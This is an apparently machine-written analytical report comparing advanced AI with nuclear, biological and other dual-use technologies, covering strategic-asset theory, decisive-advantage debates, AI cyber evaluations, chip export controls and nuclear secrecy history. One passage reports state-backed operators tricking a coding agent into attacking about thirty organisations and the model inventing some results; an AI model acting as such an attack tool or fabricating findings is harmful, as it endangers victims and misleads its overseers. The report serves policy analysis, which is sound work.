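# Dual-use technologies of great strategic weight: biotechnology, human enhancement, quantum computing and fusion compared with AI

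## Dual use, strategic leverage and the means of control

A dual-use technology is one with both peaceful and military uses or, in the life sciences, one whose results can help or harm. Nuclear fission is the standard example, since the same chain reaction heats a power station and drives a bomb. Pathogen research, gene editing, encryption, quantum computing and fusion pose similar problems. Governments have tried to control such technologies since at least 1945, with mixed success. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general AI models of a given time and the systems built on them, has revived an old argument about which technologies shift power between states and which of those anyone can keep control of.

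### Two senses of dual use

Export law works from lists of items. The European Union's 2009 regulation, since replaced, covered goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and American export rules use much the same definition. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, which compares nuclear, biological and information technology, Harris, Acton and Lin point out that such definitions rest on an item's inherent characteristics. This suits nuclear equipment well, because an official can measure a machine part's strength and diameter, check them against a list and refuse a licence.

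Biology fits this scheme badly. A finding about how a virus spreads has no separate civil and military versions, and customs controls cannot keep it from readers once it is in a journal. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee of the US National Academies, therefore defined the dilemma by who uses the technologies, since the same ones can help people who want to improve human life and people who want to commit bioterrorism. The report also listed kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they start.

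Analysts at the University of Maryland went further in 2007, proposing oversight of well-meant research that causes harm by accident as well as research that someone deliberately misuses. The definition matters in practice because laboratory leaks and foreign buyers require different controls, biosafety rules for the first and export licences for the second. AI falls under both senses of dual use, since the chips that run a model are goods, which a state can count and stop at a border, while what the model can explain to its user is knowledge.

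### What makes a technology strategic

Plenty of dual-use items matter very little to the balance of power. Officials and companies nonetheless call technologies "strategic" freely, often because the word brings money and attention. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe tried to give it a fixed meaning in "The Logic of Strategic Assets". On their account an asset is strategic when it needs attention from the top of the state, because firms and individual military services, left to themselves, would handle it in ways that cost the country ground against its rivals. They express this as a product:

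strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military and economic value. An externality is an effect on people other than those who make the decision, so a high externality score means that private buyers and sellers ignore much of what is at stake for the country. Nationalization is the degree to which the gains or losses fall on one nation and not equally on its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership.

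Because the terms multiply, a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. A cheap cure for a common cancer, for example, would be enormously important, and its inventor could never charge for all the good it did, but people in rival countries would recover too. Its scores might be 9, 9 and 0, which add up to 18 but multiply to zero, and zero is the sensible result when assessing competition between states.

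Oil shows how these factors combine. For most of the twentieth century, neither the military nor the civilian economy could run without it, so its importance was high. A refinery that buys all its crude from the cheapest foreign region saves money but exposes the whole country to an embargo. The refinery would bear only a small part of that loss, and the rest is an externality, so it has little reason to pay for a second supplier or a large reserve. The loss would also be national, because an embargo hurts the importing country while a rival with its own wells carries on. Together, these factors give a government good reason to hold stockpiles and cultivate other suppliers even when no oil company would. The score is specific to a country and a time, since the same oil makes the importer vulnerable and gives the exporter leverage.

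Ding and Dafoe call this the dependency logic and describe two more routes by which an asset becomes strategic. Under the cumulative logic, which applies to aircraft engines, for example, high entry costs and accumulated experience carry the leader further ahead, so a country whose firms drop out may never get back in. Under the infrastructure logic, a technology such as the railway raises productivity across the economy in ways its builders cannot charge for, so firms invest too little in it. The dependency logic explains chokepoints, which are inputs that a technology needs and few can supply, such as enriched uranium or leading AI chips.

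The formula's terms are hard to quantify. Importance has no common unit that covers both a fighter engine and a drug. Externality is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what firms would have done without the government's help, and the firms asking for help are the main source of information about that. Nationalization changes with alliances and with how quickly rivals copy. The formula is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for ranking technologies. It also measures how much attention a state owes an asset, which is not quite the same as how much power the asset confers.

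### Weapons, general-purpose technologies and one-time advantages

Strategic leverage is the power a technology gives its holder over others. It depends on how large and broad the technology's effects are, how fast they arrive, and how long rivals take to catch up. The mix of these factors differs greatly from one technology to another.

A decisive weapon acts quickly and affects only the outcome of a war. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, is used in most industries and works together with other inventions; its effects are broad and usually slow. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) distinguished between the two when discussing AI that matches people at most mental work. Such an AI might yield a sudden "wonder weapon" or shift the military balance more gradually as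 rival militaries adopted it at scale.

A one-time advantage lasts until its holder uses it or a rival finds out about it. An intelligence service that knows of a flaw in another state's software can read that state's files, but after the first visible use the victim can find the flaw and repair it, which ends the access. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, a first cyber strike that exploits a rival's defences all at once, looks like this kind of advantage. It would decide a conflict only if the damage persisted after the rival had repaired the flaws.

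Some historical evidence supports giving general-purpose technologies more weight than weapons. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, argue that broad technical advances and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than specific weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude, began as an aid to commercial navigation and brought distant countries within reach of European navies. An export official looking only for weapons would have missed it. Steamships and quinine also extended Europe's military reach. However, these examples were chosen with hindsight by people whose employer sells a general-purpose technology, and they do not show how often promising civilian inventions had no effect on the balance of power.

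### Decisive advantage or diffusion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises this as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". Its holder could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

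Bostrom argues that a small lead in time could become a huge lead in capability if AI progress accelerates sharply. In the historical races he looked at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is rarely enough to dominate anyone. But if an AI project's progress speeds up sharply, a competitor that enters the same phase only slightly later may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability.

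*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, which also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an AI lead would give a state a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it undermined the rival's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. The state might do this by finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

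Another doubt is whether one group could get far enough ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissenting note for Grace's summary, observed that new technologies normally spread through the world, or at least through a wartime coalition, before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, making its budget equivalent to ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output. A reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that a firm that dominant would more likely have its own assets seized by force. He accepted that a very fast jump, especially an unexpected one, could produce a decisive advantage.

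Theft also makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if progress is continuous, no single advance in capability may be enough for dominance, so the leader would need a large lead. It could hardly build one while well-resourced states were able to steal its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

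In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding finds that technological revolutions gave economic leadership to states that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economies, rather than to those that invented and monopolised the leading industry, as is usually thought. Germany had celebrated chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States as expected, because computers spread more widely and quickly through American business.

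Ding thinks a broad base of ordinary engineering skill makes the difference. Mechanics' institutes supplied it through evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities supplied it through computer science degrees in the computer age. A government that accepts this will worry less about a laboratory secret reaching a rival and more about how many of its own firms can use the technology. Ding says American policymakers are too preoccupied with leaks to China, and he warns against turning away Chinese students who add to the pool of AI engineers.

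The Japanese case is important because the two theories predict different outcomes for it, but it is also open to another reading. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book, includes several objections, among them David Kang's that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answered that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. Those figures show that Japan was a serious contender, but they don't rule out population as part of the reason it fell short.

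Daniel Drezner raises a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory in advance. He notes that general-purpose technologies are easy to recognise afterwards, and that the payoff can take decades, far longer than most politicians plan for. Ding points to attempts to identify these technologies early, such as counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary, but concedes that they cannot be precise.

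Ding and Bostrom can both be right, because they are talking about different lengths of time. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book explains how technology made Britain the economic leader and does not claim to be a complete account of how it became a great power. We cannot infer from the spread of machine tools whether a sudden military breakthrough could disarm a rival. A lead becomes decisive if its holder can turn it into a lasting advantage before others copy it, steal it or find a counter. With steam and electricity this took decades, so rivals had plenty of time. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also in the roundtable, ask whether AI might break the pattern by replacing workers fast enough to drive its own diffusion. If it did, the slow retraining of engineers, which largely accounts for the delays Ding describes, would matter much less.

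The expected speed of AI's gains also affects how rivals behave beforehand. Pruet and colleagues describe two states, one permanently behind in AI. The weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits arrive gradually, but it has a reason to strike first if it expects an abrupt and decisive jump. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

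### The means of control

Governments, funders, companies and scientists have a fairly short list of tools for keeping a dual-use technology out of the wrong hands.

- Secrecy: a government or company keeps a result, a design or a whole programme from outsiders, for instance by classifying documents and vetting staff.
- Export controls: a seller must obtain a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign buyers or nationals. The 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of what to control.
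- Conditions on research funding: an agency pays only for work that follows its rules on safety, review or subject matter. Researchers with other money may escape them.
- Licensing: an operator needs official permission to build a facility, hold a material or offer a product, and the regulator can withdraw it.
- Supplier screening: the seller checks both the customer and the order, and turns away those that look dangerous.
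- Treaties: states promise each other to limit or give up something. With verification, inspections, measurements and exchanges of data show whether they keep the promise; without it, each state relies on its own intelligence and on the others' word.
- Moratoria: scientists, funders or states agree to halt a kind of research or use, for a set time or until certain conditions hold.
- Limits on publication: authors, editors or funders withhold the details of a result, or show them only to approved readers.

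Threats of retaliation support some of these tools but cannot replace them everywhere. Harris and colleagues note that deterrence has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons for decades, but that biological and computing technology is widely available and the source of an attack is often hard to identify. Private firms and even individuals can do harm in these fields, so a promise between governments does not cover many of the possible attackers.

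Controls also become less effective over time. Robert Rosner, in the preface to the same volume, describes how rare, high-precision capabilities become ordinary. A cheap laptop now far exceeds the calculating power available to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and a well-funded terrorist group could afford a workshop of precision machine tools. Requiring a licence for a machine that anyone can buy elsewhere mostly inconveniences honest customers. Effective control depends on whether something scarce remains, and whether those who control it can agree on what to refuse.

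A comparison between AI and the other technologies therefore needs answers to the same questions for each:

- What advantage does the technology give: a weapon, a broad gain in productivity, or a secret that works once?
- Who gets it: a state, a company, or a small group?
- How soon does it arrive, counting the time needed to put an invention to use?
- How long does it last before rivals copy it or find a counter?
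- What is scarce in making it: a material, a machine, money or skilled people?
- Who controls that scarce thing, and by what means?
- What did the control achieve: did it stop the technology, slow it, or only move the work somewhere else?

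## Advanced AI: the leverage it gives and the controls on it

Much of the leverage that advanced AI gives is hard to measure. Cyberattack is an exception, because testers can build a network, have a model attack it and count how often it gets in. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results of the hardest such test the institute has run.

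### What the models could do at the end of 2026

Zero Energy is a simulated office network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, spent five months building it with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not plant a weak route for models to find.

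OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

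This does not prove that the models can break into any real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a first foothold. That may partly explain why the result looks stronger than the one in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier test by the security firm Irregular. That test found serious flaws in a range of targets but no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

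Even so, the price matters. A secret software flaw is normally a one-time advantage, but if searching for another costs a few hundred dollars, the attacker can start again the same day. Defenders can run the same search on their own systems, but repairing the flaws they find usually takes longer.

Spies have already used weaker models for cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations and used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the model's results because it sometimes invented them.

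### A technology that speeds up its own development

An AI model that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor, whereas a finished bomb doesn't speed up the design of the next one. The same model can also work on encryption, drugs or reactor design. Its holder therefore makes faster progress in many fields, rather than gaining the one new capability a weapon would provide.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI research and development has sped up inside a leading company. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October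 2025.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is rough. The central figure is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), which would put the pace without that help at about 1.2 times the old one. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real research.

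Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival and then doubles its speed while the rival does not. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from six months' worth of progress to eighteen. If both double their speed, the gap stays at six months' worth of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in three months.

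The gap grows much faster if the acceleration compounds. If each doubling of research speed requires the same amount of progress and the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, never exceeds two years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

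The word "naive" matters because ideas may get harder to find, and experiments need chips, whose supply cannot double every few months. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Whether such limits will slow progress is the main disagreement about how much leverage AI will give. The public evidence cannot settle it, partly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Secrecy is an old form of control, and here a firm used it without a government order.

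### Whether a lead would last

The best-known strategic argument that a lead in AI could last is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes an "intelligence recursion", in which many copies of an AI that does research improve AI with little human help and compress years of work into months. The first state to achieve this might gain a decisive strategic advantage, in effect a lead that no rival could close.

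Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not recommend racing for that advantage. They expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt, starting with spying and cyberattacks on training and, if those fail, going as far as strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want governments to track AI chips much as they track fissile material, and to guard model weights, so that terrorists cannot obtain either.

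The standoff holds only if rivals notice a recursion in time and can stop it. METR's experience gives some reason to doubt that they would notice in time. Even with interviews and internal data, its staff could not say whether Anthropic's pace was 1.3 or 3 times the old one. A foreign intelligence service would normally see less, so it might miss an acceleration or attack when none had occurred.

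In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals, banks and armies have good reason to be at least as careful with AI. If power comes from adoption, as Ding's history of diffusion also suggests, rivals have plenty of time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor think attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce, and they would rather build defences that work no matter who has the model.

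The argument is strongest for economic power. It is weaker for cyberattack, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to reorganise, and for AI research, because the companies that build the models are also the quickest to adopt them.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The lag between these models and the best closed ones is a direct measure of how quickly others catch up. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute found open-weight models about four months behind the closed leaders on one measure of cyber skill and about seven months behind on another. In 2025 the institute had estimated the lag at six to ten months. On general benchmarks, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's best open model trailed the best public closed ones by about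 three months in early December.

Open models can also be very cheap. The institute paid about $85 for a long test run with a leading closed model from Anthropic and $1.19 for one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model.

A lead of a few months can now mean a large difference in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all of its attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski report a similar contrast for Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. These comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released, so the real lead is longer than the published lag by an unknown amount.

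### Chips as the chokepoint

Ideas and trained models are easy to copy, so hardware is the scarce resource. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of frontier computing power.

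American software and equipment are so common in chip factories that the United States can claim authority over chips made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, has used that authority since October 2022. Its first rule required a licence to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of the links between chips. It also restricted the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

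Nvidia soon had versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower links and nearly the same computing performance. In October 2023 the Bureau therefore dropped the link-speed limit. It now relied on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, above the main licence threshold of 4,800. The 2023 rule also covered dozens of other countries, as well as companies anywhere with a parent based in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has a large, fast memory that suits it to running trained models. Its engineers had a legal product ready within months of each new threshold.

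The Biden administration's last attempt, in January 2025, was a worldwide framework usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, with easy access for close allies, caps for most others and a near-ban for states under arms embargo. It would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. After protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

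US policy on direct sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government began requiring a licence for the H20. By August it was willing to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, more than three times the threshold for requiring a licence. If the government will waive a control for a share of the revenue, rivals have little reason to expect the control to last, and allies have little reason to bear the cost of matching it.

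### The Nvidia affair and the remote-access rule

For years, a Chinese company could legally rent abroad the chips it could not buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export. A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and let a customer in Beijing use them remotely.

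A scandal at Nvidia drew attention to such arrangements in November 2026. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to step down* (2026) says US authorities had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. President Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he knew nothing of any spying.

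Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner with priority access to chips, and CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed over possible export violations. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

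The Commerce Department filed its new rule four days after the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Wiley describes the rule as long-awaited, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd for an export rule. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI of any kind.

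The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It works as follows:

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Subsidiaries of such companies count too.
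- "Large" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit.
- Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence wherever the end customer is, because the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller reports the sale.
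- Recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt from the remote-access requirement.

The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which startled American markets in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP. A single rental contract below the threshold would therefore be too small to train such a model as quickly. Several contracts with unconnected data centres might be enough for other work, such as running models for customers or generating training data. Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers, and on officials being able to tell a recommender system from a language model when both run on the same chips. The Bureau will also judge applications case by case, so the government of the day can make the rule as strict or as lenient as it wants.

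### How the controls leak

Smugglers get around export controls on AI chips by ordering servers through a buyer in a permitted country and moving them on through a chain of resellers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the government that licenses these chips has no reliable way of knowing where they are, a degree of uncertainty that nuclear inspectors would not accept for plutonium.

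Distillation avoids the chip controls because no controlled item crosses a border. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This transfers part of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the original cost. The technique is common and legal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

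On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it is better suited to catching up than to overtaking.

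After four years of chip controls, Chinese developers are still within months of the best public American models. We cannot know how close they would be without the controls. The controls may limit how much AI China can run more than how good its models are, since a country short of chips can download an excellent model and still be unable to run many copies of it. That is a considerable handicap when users deploy AI in teams of thousands of agents.

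### Binding duties and voluntary promises

Export law can also apply to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, whom the company could not quickly tell apart from other users. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic has released new models since, but allies now know that Washington can cut off their access within days. This gives the United States leverage over allies as well as rivals, but it also gives allies a reason to prefer open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

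The main American commitments on safety are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The Accord sets no legal penalty for missing either date.

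Companies also set their own limits and decide for themselves when a model has reached them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

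| Duty | Who has it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced AI chips and large-scale remote access | Exporters, resellers and data centres | Binding under US export law, with prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations |
| The June 2026 order on model access | Anthropic | Binding under US export law |
| Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents | Large developers covered by California's 2025 frontier AI law | Binding, with civil fines |
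| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Providers of the most capable models in the European Union | Binding under the EU's AI Act, with fines |
| Ban on distilling a competitor | Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic | Contract only, and hard to enforce abroad |
| Safety teams and outside auditors under the White House Accord | Six American companies | Voluntary |
| Capability thresholds in companies' own safety policies | The companies that wrote them | Voluntary |

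## Nuclear fission: secrecy, the Baruch Plan and inspections

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a heavy atom such as uranium, which releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split further atoms, they start a chain reaction. Physicists tried to keep knowledge of this process secret before any government did. Governments later passed secrecy laws, bought up uranium ore and considered a plan for international ownership, and eventually settled on inspections.

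### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the form he then had in mind.

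News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released, and too few would make a chain reaction impossible. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, that physicists in England, France and America discuss such results only in private. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

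Szilard and Fermi had by then found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish priority, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

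The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists backed it, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, but the French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. He also needed to publish first to raise money for industrial nuclear power, and he expected copies to reach Germany anyway. In Weart's account, the final provocation was an American press release that wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with his team's discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.

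Nearly everyone else was ready to join a halt to publication, but Joliot's laboratory refused, and the plan collapsed. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

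The war led British, French and German scientists to withhold their fission papers by the end of 1939, while Americans went on publishing. The US government's uranium committee did not want to censor research, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back a paper on reactors. Fermi lost his temper but then agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper pointing to the element later named plutonium.

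In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on a closely related discovery, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee passed sensitive papers to a small circle of researchers and promised the authors eventual publication with the original date, which removed one of the main reasons for refusing, the fear of losing credit. Szilard had also wanted to pay young physicists for the papers they could not publish. The *Physical Review* published the withheld papers in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

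The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the halt did some good. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, agrees with Weart that the American figure, if published, might have changed the German programme considerably. But that programme had other troubles. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes it as divided and fragmented, with perhaps 1,000 people in all. When the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

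### The silence, the spies and the test of 1949

Breit's committee kept results secret, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from American journals. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

The letter's importance is easy to overstate. The museum's profile, *Georgy Flerov*, notes that Stalin may never have seen it. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report in autumn 1941 on the feasibility of a bomb, although Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist whose calculations lay behind that report, reviewed Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995 and doubted that the letter would have been enough by itself. By the time Stalin approved a small project in September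 1942, he had also received word of German work.

The Manhattan Project replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangement with military secrecy, under which staff learned only what their tasks required. Secrecy kept the bomb from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, whose best sources volunteered. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, passed on details of the design out of communist conviction, and neither knew the other was spying. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet device was nearly identical to the one the Americans had tested in 1945.

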